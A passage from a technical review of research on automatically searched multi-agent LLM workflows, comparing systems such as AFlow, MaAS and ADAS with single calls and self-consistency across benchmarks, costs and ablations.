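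That percentage understates the loss, because a plain call already scores 73.2. The full system adds only 8.9 points, and renaming the operators removed more than half of them. Renaming also leaves other clues to what the steps do. SWIFT's own workflows contain plain English instructions such as "Extract ONLY the final numerical answer", and if the renamed examples kept such instructions, a model could work out what most steps do without the operator names. The experiment shows that names are not essential, but it does not separate the effect of topology from that of wording.

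Removing the examples shows what finished workflows contribute beyond the task description, the operator list and the rules. On GSM8K the score fell by 3.1 points, and the resulting workflow still beat a plain call. On MATH the score fell to 2.47%, or 12 of 486 problems. A plain call solves 46% of them, so a poor topology cannot be the whole explanation. A reviewer that spoils some answers might lower the score by ten points, but not 44. On almost every problem, the workflow must have crashed or returned its answer in a form the grader rejected. MATH requires answers in a LaTeX box, which is harder to get right by accident than GSM8K's single number.

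The examples from the wrong field support this reading. A MATH workflow that the model wrote after seeing only programming workflows scored 47.74%. Those examples contain no mathematics and no suitable topology, yet they restored 45 of the 53 lost points. They show what a working program looks like in this framework, which was most of what the model lacked. Shuffling the lines of the examples destroyed this information, and the MATH score fell to zero.

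The wrong examples lowered the score more on MBPP. With only mathematics workflows to copy, SWIFT scored 70.4%, slightly below a plain call and 12.9 points below the full system. Its mathematics workflows typically sample several solutions and choose among them, while its programming workflows run the code, read the error and try again. A model that has seen only mathematics workflows apparently doesn't come up with this run-and-retry pattern on its own. This is the study's best evidence that topology matters, and again it comes from a task where the right topology gives the model test results.

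Removing the output contracts, which are a matter of wording, lowered performance by 4.1 points and also changed the topology. Without them, the model wrote five steps instead of two for GSM8K and six instead of two for HumanEval, and both workflows scored more than four points lower. Du and colleagues think the model adds votes and repair steps when the form of the answer is unclear. The step counts may not be reliable, though, because the GSM8K workflow printed in their appendix makes five calls, not two.

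The result for each of these conditions seems to come from one generated workflow. The losses of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.9 points from removing the advice, the contracts and the names are within the noise seen in AFlow's MATH log, so they cannot be ranked. The collapse on MATH and the 12.9-point loss on MBPP are far too large to be explained by that kind of noise.

### Can one conversation replace a team?

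Many workflows call their steps agents and give them job titles such as solver, critic or editor. If the same model plays all of them, it is unclear what the separation adds. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* contains a formal proposition that a single model in a single conversation can reproduce such a workflow exactly.

At step t, the workflow picks an agent i and sends the shared model b that agent's system prompt pᵢ, which describes its role, together with the history so far, hₜ₋₁. The reply joins the history, along with the result of any tool the agent used. The single-model version keeps one conversation and changes the system prompt to pᵢ at each step. According to the proposition, both procedures produce the same probability distribution over complete transcripts if three conditions hold:

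1. Tools are deterministic, which means that the same input always has the same effect. A calculator qualifies, but a live web search may not.
2. The rule for choosing the next step uses only the visible history and the tool results. "If the tests fail, call the repair agent" qualifies. A rule that consults one agent's private notes does not.
3. The model always picks its output deterministically, or both procedures use the same random numbers.

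The proof is by induction on the steps. Both procedures start with the same question. Suppose their histories match up to step t − 1. Both then choose the same agent by the second condition, so they send the same model the same prompt and history. The model's distribution over replies depends only on its weights and input, so it is the same for both. Any tool then returns the same result by the first condition, so the histories match up to step t.

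The third condition is stricter than necessary. If the two procedures sample independently, each step still draws from the same distribution, so the full transcripts have the same distribution. Sharing random numbers only adds that each pair of runs is identical. The argument also doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. A model call has no memory beyond its input, so an "agent" in such a workflow is just a prompt and its context.

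### Where the implementation departs from the proof

The OneFlow paper tests a different system from the one in the proposition. Its system appends each new role prompt to the conversation as a user message and keeps everything before it, so later steps read all the earlier role prompts and answers. In the original workflow, a step sees only what the code passes to it.

This matters most for voting. AFlow's HotpotQA workflow, for example, picks among three answers that the model wrote independently. If the model writes them in one conversation, it sees the first answer before writing the second and may well repeat it, and a vote among repeated answers can't correct an error. A reviewer has a similar problem when it reads the draft in the same conversation where the model wrote it.

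Adding to the end saves computation. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, and it can reuse them as long as the beginning of the input stays the same. If the conversation only grows, the model processes just the new part. The version in the proposition replaces the system prompt at the start of the input, so the model can't reuse the cache from that point on. An exact reproduction therefore can't get the full saving.

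Suppose a workflow answers a 1,000-token question in three steps. Each step has a 100-token role prompt and a 300-token reply, and its input includes everything before it. As separate calls, the steps have inputs of 1,100, 1,500 and 1,900 tokens, or 4,500 in total. In one cached conversation, the model processes the question and the three role prompts once, for a total of 1,300 tokens. The replies total 900 tokens either way. At GPT-4o mini's list prices, the conversation would cost about 40% less.

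### Scores and costs in one conversation

The experiment ran two sets of workflows with GPT-4o mini, first as separate calls and then as one conversation. One set came from AFlow and the other from OneFlow, a variant of AFlow in which one model proposes a change and another trims it to save money. Each cell gives the score and the cost of running the whole test set.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
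|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1, $0.198 | 91.1, $0.198 | 91.6, $0.026 | 92.1, $0.020 |
| MBPP | 78.8, $0.393 | 78.8, $0.283 | 81.1, $0.070 | 81.4, $0.063 |
| GSM8K | 93.6, $1.134 | 92.9, $0.697 | 93.0, $0.623 | 93.3, $0.387 |
| MATH | 55.6, $2.343 | 53.8, $2.039 | 53.4, $0.819 | 54.1, $0.677 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1, $1.438 | 68.4, $0.530 | 73.5, $0.278 | 73.5, $0.278 |
| DROP | 83.1, $0.771 | 81.1, $0.345 | 81.1, $0.322 | 81.7, $0.284 |
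| Average score, total cost | 78.9, $6.28 | 77.7, $4.09 | 79.0, $2.14 | 79.4, $1.71 |

OneFlow's workflows perform as well in one conversation as in separate calls, but they are so short that there is little to merge. On HotpotQA, the score, cost and token counts are identical in both versions, which suggests that the workflow is a single call.

AFlow's longer workflows are the better test, and four of the six lost accuracy. HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4, DROP by 2.0 points and MATH by 1.8. HotpotQA has 800 test questions and scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between repeated runs, so the 3.7-point drop is real for this workflow. The OneFlow paper's summary says that one conversation matches or slightly exceeds the original, which holds for OneFlow's workflows but not for this one. AFlow's HotpotQA workflow lost some of the benefit of its separate steps when every step could read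 the whole history.

Token counts confirm that the conversation doesn't reproduce the workflow, since an exact copy at temperature 0 would write about the same amount of text. On GSM8K, AFlow's workflow wrote 1,107 tokens per question as separate calls and 840 as one conversation. Almost 40% of the saving there comes from this shorter output rather than from the cache.

The rest of the saving is an estimate. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers, where the experimenters could not control the cache, so they counted each prompt in the final conversation once, which assumes a perfect cache that costs nothing. The HotpotQA figure also disagrees with the token counts reported elsewhere in the paper. At list prices, 5,572 input tokens and 655 output tokens for each of 800 questions come to $0.98, not $0.53, which would make the saving about 32% instead of 63%.

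Measurements with an open model, Qwen3-8B, on HumanEval show no loss of accuracy and no real saving from running a workflow in one conversation instead of as separate agents. AFlow's workflow went from 86.8% to 90.5% accuracy and from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds per problem. OneFlow's went from 87.0% to 87.4% and from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds, and its throughput fell by 31%. Input tokens rose by about 40% for both workflows, but caching roughly offset the increase.

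The larger saving came from simpler workflows. When run as separate calls, OneFlow's workflows cost a third as much as AFlow's and had the same average score. On HumanEval, AFlow's workflow generated 1,880 tokens per problem and scored 90.1%, while OneFlow's generated 205 and scored 91.6%. Most of the extra steps that AFlow's search added evidently did not improve the score.

### A pilot with two different models

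The proposition does not apply when agents run on different models, which may have different knowledge and make different mistakes. In a small pilot, the OneFlow paper let AFlow build workflows that used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared them with the workflows AFlow built for each model alone.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini only | Claude 3.5 Haiku only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
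| HumanEval | 90.1 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| Average | 78.9 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

The mixed workflow never beat the better single-model workflow by more than half a point, and on HumanEval and MBPP it fell almost four points short. Its main advantage was price. It matched Haiku's average score but cost $6.40 over the six test sets, compared with $22.83 for Haiku alone. GPT-4o mini alone cost about the same as the mixed workflow.

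This result comes from one search per benchmark with one pair of models of similar strength, so it is weak evidence about mixed teams in general. The optimiser's instructions also required it to give both models meaningful roles, so it had to use the weaker model even on a benchmark where the other was better. A fairer test would let the search drop a model and use two models that fail on different questions.

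### What each part contributes

The evidence that prompt wording matters is stronger than the evidence for topology or separate agents. On MATH, improving the prompt for a single call helped at least as much as taking nine votes, and the difference between two ordinary hand-written prompts was even larger. Similarly, MaAS lost most of its lead over self-consistency on MATH when it could no longer rewrite its operators. However, much of what counts as better wording gets the model to give its answer in the form the grader accepts.

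The evidence that topology matters is strong only where a step gives the model information it didn't have, such as a test result. Elsewhere the gains are a few points, about as much as AFlow's scores differ between papers. The evidence doesn't show whether prompts or topology matter more in general. Published accounts of what MASS found also conflict, since the OneFlow paper cites it for the view that prompts matter more, and Du and colleagues cite it for the view that topology does.

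These experiments show no benefit from using separate agents as such when the agents share a model. The text each call reads can matter, and the drop on HotpotQA suggests that hiding earlier steps from later ones sometimes raises scores by a few points. A designer can do that without assigning roles to the calls. None of the four studies holds the number of model calls fixed throughout, so some of the gains attributed to structure may come from extra sampling.

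## Searched workflows against repeated sampling: a 2026 audit

If extra sampling explains most of a workflow's gain, self-consistency should do about as well as a searched workflow on the same model. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, a June 2026 audit by researchers at Salesforce and three universities, tests this by comparing six automatic systems with a majority vote over five samples. It uses harder benchmarks and mostly stronger models than the AFlow and MaAS experiments did.

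### Six systems, four models and five votes

Three of the systems are ADAS, AFlow and MaAS. The other three organise a team for each question:

- DyLAN starts with four agents in different roles, such as a physicist and a chemist, and keeps the ones that a model ranks highest.
- MAS-Zero answers the question with four standard methods, then designs five more workflows, and a verifier picks one of the answers.
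- MAS-Orchestra uses a model trained with reinforcement learning to pass the question to sub-agents, which can debate an answer or criticise and revise it.

The base models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The audit used the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and three benchmarks that are new to this report. HLE-Maths is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard graduate-level problems. SWE-Bench Lite requires a code change that fixes a real bug in a Python project, graded by hidden unit tests. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a fixed collection.

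Each benchmark had 32 validation questions and about 168 test questions. The paper lists 268 test questions for BrowseComp-Plus, but several of its scores are only possible with 168. Results are averages over three runs, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the auditors ran once because of the cost. They kept the systems' default settings, except that they shortened the ADAS searches on the expensive combinations.

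### Scores and costs with GPT-5

Each cell gives the accuracy and the cost in dollars, rounded to the dollar.

| System | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought call | 87.14, $7 | 29.87, $34 | 43.91, $15 | 83.33, $13 |
| Self-consistency (five samples) | 87.35, $46 | 33.92, $116 | 57.09, $286 | 83.92, $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.33, $38 | 35.51, $115 | 55.97, $227 | 76.19, $46 |
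| MAS-Zero | 86.75, $637 | 38.20, $1,288 | 45.52, $998 | 71.63, $1,370 |
| AFlow | 84.13, $275 | 32.73, $785 | 39.05, $998 | 75.79, $190 |
| MaAS | 86.95, $39 | 35.32, $221 | 32.71, $95 | 81.55, $126 |
| ADAS | 85.23, $832 | 34.60, $847 | 27.23, $125 | 67.63, $650 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.54, $42 | 37.64, $147 | 41.79, $84 | 77.91, $87 |

Self-consistency beat all six systems on three of the four benchmarks, and on all four with GPT-4o. A good workflow is supposed to help weaker models more, so the GPT-4o result is stronger evidence against the six systems.

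On GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, though, self-consistency was hardly worth its price either, and a single call was the best choice. Five samples from GPT-5 scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than a single call, respectively, but cost more than five times as much.

The audit's claim that self-consistency often wins at under a tenth of the cost holds for only some systems. With GPT-5, only four of the 24 results from automatic systems cost at least ten times as much as self-consistency, three from MAS-Zero and one from ADAS. Nine cost less than self-consistency, including all four from DyLAN and two from MaAS.

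A better model helped far more than any workflow. One chain-of-thought call to GPT-5 beat the best automatic system on GPT-4o by 18 to 34 points on every benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5 cost $7 for the whole test set, while AFlow on GPT-4o cost $131 and scored 52.01. Zhang and colleagues had shown a cheap model with an AFlow workflow matching GPT-4o on short programming problems, but the two models were only about five points apart there with plain calls. A workflow may close a gap of that size, but nothing in the audit suggests that it can close one of 30 points.

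### The exception on HLE-Maths

Five of the six systems beat self-consistency on HLE-Maths with GPT-5. MAS-Zero had the largest lead, 4.3 points or about seven questions, but cost eleven times as much as self-consistency. MAS-Orchestra gained 3.7 points and cost 27% more, excluding the cost of training its orchestrator. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN scored 32.14, self-consistency 26.19 and AFlow 19.05. Each of these scores comes from a single run.

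The auditors suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before a complex workflow helps it. GPT-4o, which solved about 8 of the 168 problems, gained nothing. But GPT-5 also gained nothing on the three other benchmarks, so ability can't be the whole explanation. Voting may also be weak on this kind of task. When a model gets a hard problem right in only one or two samples out of five, the right answer often loses the vote, but a debate or a reviewer can sometimes still recognise it. HLE-Maths also leaves far more room for improvement than GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 is already right 87% of the time.

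MaAS led by only 1.4 points on HLE-Maths, even though it had the further advantage of running code, which the self-consistency baseline could not do. HLE-Maths was the only benchmark on which the auditors gave MaAS the Programmer operator.

There were smaller exceptions on GPQA-Diamond, where DyLAN beat self-consistency by 4.2 points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less both times. It lost by 5.0 points with GPT-5, however, so these differences may just be noise.

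### What the dollar figures include

The audit's costs include search and validation as well as answering the test questions. Including the search matters a great deal because its one-time cost is spread over a small test set. With AFlow's default settings, the search on GPQA-Diamond takes 20 rounds × 5 passes × 32 questions, or 3,200 workflow runs, to find a workflow that answers 166 questions.

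The workflow that AFlow found there with GPT-5 makes four calls per question. If each call costs as much as the single call in the table, running the workflow on the whole test set would cost about $29, against $46 for self-consistency. The search would account for the other $246 or so of AFlow's cost. AFlow would then become cheaper than self-consistency after roughly 2,300 questions, although it would still be 3.2 points less accurate. MaAS's workflows on BrowseComp-Plus average 1.4 calls per question, which should cost about $18 for the whole test set, so most of the $126 is probably training.

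Some of the cost figures cannot include the search. ADAS is listed at $6.00 on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-4o, but a 30-round search on 32 questions takes 960 workflow runs, which would cost about $8 even if each made only one chain-of-thought call. The accuracy columns are therefore a better guide than the cost columns, and a buyer with a million questions to answer should work out the per-question cost separately.

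### What the searches built

In the audit, AFlow produced 14 final workflows across five datasets (the four benchmarks and a synthetic finance task) and three models. Seven of them sent the same prompt to the model three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored below self-consistency.

The auditors call this structure functionally identical to self-consistency. It is close, but it takes three samples instead of five and uses AFlow's Ensemble step rather than counting answers. These differences could easily lower its score by a point or two.

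AFlow had little else to build with, however. On every dataset, the auditors gave it three operators: a call with any prompt, a chain-of-thought call, and Ensemble. They left out Programmer and Test, which run code. In the earlier experiments, much of AFlow's best-established gain probably came from running a test before answering. The audit therefore doesn't show that AFlow would rediscover voting if it could run code. It does show that half the time, nothing AFlow tried beat asking the same question three times, even though it could write a reviewer, a planner or a chain of specialists as custom prompts.

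The auditors sorted the agents that ADAS wrote by the patterns in their code, such as voting, verification and aggregation. On GPQA-Diamond, agents with a voting pattern averaged 82.19%, 1.34 points above the average for all agents, and the more specialised patterns gained almost nothing. ADAS's validation accuracy peaked early and later declined in the audit, whereas Hu, Lu and Clune had reported steady improvement on ARC. The auditors wrote to them and learned that the ARC results came from scoring every candidate directly on the test set and reporting the best one, so some of that improvement came from selecting candidates that scored well by chance.

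In DyLAN, all the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they usually had nothing to discuss. Agents that all had the same generic role scored 54.4%, against 53.4% for agents with expert roles, a difference of fewer than two questions.

MAS-Zero's verifier mostly picked early answers. With GPT-4o, it chose the first answer, a plain chain of thought, more than 45% of the time, and answers from the five later search rounds less than 15% of the time. The auditors attribute this to a bias towards whatever comes first. They may be right, but choosing the first of nine identical answers doesn't affect accuracy, and the selection counts don't separate such cases from those where the answers differ.

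### Why an accurate model teaches a controller so little

MaAS is supposed to learn which operators suit which question. With GPT-5, the share of activations that went to each operator looked like this:

| Operator | GPQA-Diamond | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 24.1% | 74.2% |
| Chain of thought | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Self-consistency | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Ensemble | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| Self-Refine | 14.2% | 6.9% |
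| Early exit | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Calls per question | 6.0 | 1.4 |

An untrained controller would give each of the six operators about 17%. On GPQA-Diamond, MaAS ended up not far from there.

This follows from the training rule, under which MaAS learns about accuracy only from questions where its four sampled workflows get different results. If all four are right, they get almost equal weights, so the updates roughly cancel on average. Suppose the controller picks operator A 60% of the time and operator B 40% of the time, and the reward is the same either way. Each pick of A raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.4, and each pick of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

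With a strong model, all four workflows often score the same on a question. If each workflow is right 87% of the time and the workflows fail independently, all four are right on 57% of questions. That leaves about 14 of the 32 training questions with any difference in accuracy to learn from. The real number is probably lower, because a model tends to fail the same questions each time.

The audit also can't separate the effect of a saturated model from that of a short training run. The auditors trained MaAS for one round on 32 questions, or 128 workflow runs. A controller that starts near uniform and sees perhaps ten informative questions would stay near uniform with any model. HLE-Maths, where GPT-5 gets only a third of the problems right, would be a good benchmark for testing this, but the audit reports operator shares only for the two benchmarks in the table.

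On BrowseComp-Plus the controller did move, towards the cheapest option. The auditors attribute this to the cost term, which dominates when accuracy gives no signal and some workflows cost much more than others. That explanation is a little puzzling, because the published formula counts cost only as a share of the four workflows' total, so expensive questions should not weigh more than cheap ones. The routing still looks sensible to me. A single call scored within 0.6 points of five votes, so mostly making one call is consistent with the controller's objective.

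### Where the audit is weak

The audit's comparison gives its baseline, self-consistency, some advantage. The paper's table reports the best score observed for self-consistency across the experiments with the different systems, while each automatic system gets its own average. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-4o, self-consistency varied by 3.7 points between runs. If the auditors chose the best of six three-run averages, luck alone would add about 2.7 points, slightly more than self-consistency's 2.6-point lead over AFlow there. The project page for *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* also suggests that the paper's baseline scores are favorable. It gives self-consistency with GPT-5 a score of 49.1% on the finance task, while the paper gives 57.0%. The score for the auditors' hand-designed workflow on the same task differs by only 0.2 points between the two.

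The SWE-Bench Lite baseline is also hard to interpret. Two correct bug fixes rarely have identical text, so counting matching answers would pick a fix almost at random. Yet self-consistency raised GPT-5's score by 13.2 points, at 19 times the cost of a single call. The baseline probably chose fixes another way, such as by having a model compare them.

The audit tested the automatic systems on tasks their designers never planned for. On SWE-Bench Lite, four of the six scored below a single call with GPT-5, and AFlow scored 0.00 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost certainly because its workflow returned answers in the wrong form. AFlow's optimiser instructions also seem to work properly only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the audit did not use. The auditors describe the audit as a test of what these systems do out of the box. It is a fair test of that, but it gives little indication of what they could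 do after some adaptation.

The validation set is also small. If a workflow is right 87% of the time, its score on 32 random questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so a search could hardly distinguish it from a workflow that was truly three points better.

The two benchmarks meant to test agents may not have done so. A single call to GPT-5 scored 83% on BrowseComp-Plus, which would be very surprising unless the prompt already contained the relevant documents. The auditors acknowledge that they did not test live tool use or complex shell environments.

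Finally, the self-consistency baseline always uses five samples, whatever the other system costs. Where self-consistency beats a more expensive system, this strengthens the result. The mismatch matters on HLE-Maths, where MAS-Zero won at eleven times the cost, because we don't know what self-consistency would have scored with 55 samples. MAS-Orchestra's gain at nearly equal cost is the audit's best evidence that structure can help.

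### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did control the budget by limiting thinking tokens, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. A single agent got the whole allowance in one call, while a multi-agent system divided the same allowance among its members.

They compared five hand-designed systems with a single agent on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The sequential system splits a question into steps and passes notes from one step to the next. The other four give agents separate subtasks, give them different roles, have them debate, or have a judge pick among independent answers (the ensemble). The table shows average accuracy over the two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini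 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team by 3.0 points. At 10,000 tokens, its lead was only 0.3 points, and debate beat it by 3.0 points on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 100 tokens, the teams beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela note that no system can do useful reasoning with so few tokens.

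The ensemble column is closest to self-consistency, and its scores were poor until the token budget was large. With 1,000 tokens, one long chain of thought beat several short ones by 8.5 points. So repeated sampling is not always the best use of a fixed token budget for a reasoning model. The audit gave each of its five samples a full token allowance, which avoids this problem but uses more tokens.

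The models often stopped before reaching their token limits. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the sequential system. The sequential system did worse despite using about twice as many tokens.

Tran and Kiela also counted the questions on which the two systems disagreed, which most workflow papers leave out. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as the sequential system. For Qwen3-30B, the counts were 96 and 60. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The sequential system did worse overall but answered some questions that the single agent missed. With Gemini, it explored about twice as many names and places, which sometimes turned up the right answer but more often led it away from the question.

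The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. Let C be everything a single agent has in its context, M a message written from C, and Y the right answer. By the data processing inequality, M cannot carry more information about Y than C does, or I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). A perfect reasoner would therefore never do worse by reading C instead of M. But a mathematics problem contains all the information needed to determine its answer, and models still get such problems wrong. They lack computation, which a good summary or a second attempt can supply.

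Tran and Kiela allow for this by supposing that a real model uses its context imperfectly. They tested this by corrupting the context for Qwen3-30B. The sequential system overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random words or mask symbols, but the single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest setting when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. The study covers text questions without tools, and people designed all of its teams, so it can't rule out that a search would find something better.

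### Two systems that still beat self-consistency

Some 2026 papers still report clear gains over self-consistency. *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each question into subtasks and searches for a workflow for each one while answering, with no training beforehand. Wang and colleagues report that FlowMAS leads on three base models.

| System | Base model | Self-consistency | New system | Lead |
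|---|---|---|---|---|
| HierFlow | GPT-4o mini | 73.69 | 78.74 | 5.05 |
| FlowMAS | GPT-4o mini | 73.28 | 81.40 | 8.12 |
| FlowMAS | Gemma 4 26B | 80.77 | 86.92 | 6.15 |
| FlowMAS | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.03 | 70.50 | 10.47 |

Neither paper matches budgets. HierFlow uses about 37,000 input tokens and 24,000 output tokens on each MATH question, which costs $0.020. If one sampled solution takes 1,000 output tokens, the same money would buy about 30 samples from GPT-4o mini, but the baseline had five. Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 by default, so those five were probably close to identical. Their cost comparison includes Flow, a similar system, but not self-consistency.

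HierFlow's ablation does contain some evidence that structure helps. Accuracy rises with spending across the full system and three versions that skip part of the search or the check on when to search: 48.77% at $0.006 per question, 50.62% at $0.013, 53.70% for the full system at $0.020 and 55.14% at $0.027. A version that searches without first splitting the question into subtasks cost the most, at $0.036, but scored only 51.23%. The comparison still doesn't show that any of these versions beats 30 varied samples.

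The FlowMAS table of token use also omits self-consistency, and Wang and colleagues do not state how many samples that baseline took. On HumanEval with Llama 3.1 8B, FlowMAS led the baseline by 17.2 points. It used about 6,900 tokens per problem, probably enough for a dozen plain attempts, and had an operator that runs the public tests and repairs the code, which the baseline lacked. One baseline figure also looks wrong. Self-consistency with Gemma is listed at 87.6 on HumanEval with no variation between runs, the same figure printed for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 points below a plain call to Gemma. Correcting it would reduce the average lead on Gemma by less than a point, so the unequal budgets and the test operator are the larger concerns.

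## Tasks on which structure raises the score

The audit's four public benchmarks may be poorly suited to workflows, since few of their questions split into parts that separate calls can handle. To check this, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* adds Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR), a task built to reward divided work. With GPT-5, a workflow the auditors designed by hand for SMFR solved 96.5% of the 588 test problems, while self-consistency solved 57.0%.

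### A problem with three investors

An SMFR problem contains 30 days of prices for several stocks and a list of trades by two to six investors. All the investors have also sold shares of the same stock that they have not yet bought. The task is to find which investor could have bought those shares earliest (or, in half the problems, latest) and still reached a given overall profit.

In the audit's example, George sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84. His other trades cost $52,627 and earned $957, and the target is a 1% profit. If he pays p dollars per Nvidia share, his total cost is 52,627 + 64p and his total profit is 957 + 64 × (184.84 − p). The profit is at least 1% of the cost if

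p ≤ (184.84 + (957 − 526.27) / 64) / 1.01 = 189.67

Nvidia closed below that price on December 29, so George could have bought on that day. The same calculation gives Michael a limit of $181.82, which Nvidia first met on January 20. Kevin's limit is $165.97, which Nvidia never met. George wins.

The arithmetic is easy, but in a single call the model has to find many prices and repeat the calculation for every investor, and one mistake can change the winner.

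### The hand-designed workflow

The auditors' workflow starts with a call that turns the question into a structured record of the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner. Python code then starts a separate chain of calls for each investor. One call copies out the investor's trades and prices, a second calculates the price limit from those figures alone, and a third finds the dates that meet it. The code then compares the dates and picks the winner. If each step is one call, a problem takes between 7 and 19 calls.

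| System | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought call | 20.1 | 18.9 | 48.5 | $147 |
| Self-consistency (five samples) | 22.1 | 26.1 | 57.0 | $478 |
| DyLAN | 18.9 | 32.7 | 61.3 | $1,190 |
| AFlow | 19.8 | 20.3 | 56.9 | $901 |
| MaAS | 19.2 | 23.4 | 54.5 | $795 |
| ADAS | 14.8 | 23.6 | 20.2 | $427 |
| MAS-Zero | 13.2 | 15.8 | 33.8 | $9,239 |
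| Hand-designed workflow | 22.6 | 36.1 | 96.5 | $555 |

With GPT-5, the hand-designed workflow scored 39.5 points higher than self-consistency and cost only 16% more, so the larger budget can't explain the lead. With GPT-OSS-120B, the workflow scored 10 points higher than self-consistency at about a third of the cost.

GPT-4o gained nothing, which the auditors attribute to persistent mistakes in retrieval and calculation. Its scores are no better than naming an investor at random, which would be right about 25% of the time if every problem that has a winner has exactly one. GPT-OSS-120B with self-consistency also scores at that level.

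The automatic systems gained little. The auditors found three significant improvements over self-consistency. DyLAN gained 6.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4.3 with GPT-5, and MAS-Orchestra gained 6.0 with GPT-5. All three cost 1.9 to 5 times as much as self-consistency.

AFlow could have built something close to the hand-designed workflow from custom calls and Python code, but with GPT-4o its search ended with another three-sample vote. The search used only 16 validation problems, but that is enough to detect a jump from 57% to 96%, or from about 9 problems solved to 15. So with GPT-5 the optimiser most likely never proposed a working version of the design. AFlow changes one thing at a time, and a half-finished split into investors may well score worse than a plain vote.

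### What the Python code contributes

The audit did not test the hand-designed workflow without its Python code, so the code's share of the gain is unknown. Using code for the final comparison probably adds little, because GPT-5 should have no trouble sorting six dates. The paper describes code choosing the winner, while the project page describes an "aggregator agent" doing so. In both descriptions, the calculations come from model calls.

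The code probably matters more for what it makes the model do, which is to run the full procedure for every investor. Suppose a problem needs a correct result for each of its investors, of whom there are 4.2 on average, and the results fail independently. A single call that solves 48.5% of problems then handles each investor correctly about 84% of the time, and the hand-designed workflow does so more than 99% of the time. (An error about one investor doesn't always change the winner, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.)

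Part of this improvement may come from task knowledge built into the workflow. The auditors wrote both the problems and the workflow, and its steps follow the reference solution closely. The question asks for a 1% "overall portfolio profit", and it isn't obvious that the cost of the Nvidia shares counts towards the total. Leaving it out raises the limit for George from $189.67 to $191.57, which can change the dates that qualify. If the workflow's prompts settled this point, GPT-5 had help that it lacked in a single call, and voting couldn't make up for that if all five samples misread the question the same way.

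The audit's limit of 32,000 tokens per call may matter too. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million output tokens, the costs in the table imply an average of roughly 16,000 to 24,000 tokens per single attempt, so the longest attempts may have hit the limit. The calls in the hand-designed workflow are much shorter.

Two single-call baselines would help separate these explanations. One would spell out the procedure in its prompt. The other would copy the data into a Python program and run it, as AFlow's Programmer operator does. If either scored above 90%, most of the gain would come from the instructions or the interpreter rather than from dividing the work.

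### Puzzles and 28,568 workflows

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, looked for gains from structure on logic puzzles. They used AFlow, which normally keeps only its best workflow, but kept every workflow that ran. The puzzles came from *Enigmata* (2025), a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

Researchers replaced AFlow's operators with six patterns for arranging LLM calls. In Sequential, each worker passes its output to the next. In Star, several workers answer separately and an aggregator combines their answers. In SharedMemory, workers take turns adding to one document, and in Debate, they read each other's proposals. The last two patterns are Star with a coordinator and Debate with a moderator.

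GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano carried them out, with at most 20 calls per puzzle. Cadet and colleagues ran five searches of 20 rounds for each combination of puzzle, difficulty and worker models. They discarded the workflows that crashed and four sliding-tile puzzles on which every workflow scored zero, which left 28,568 workflows on 26 puzzles.

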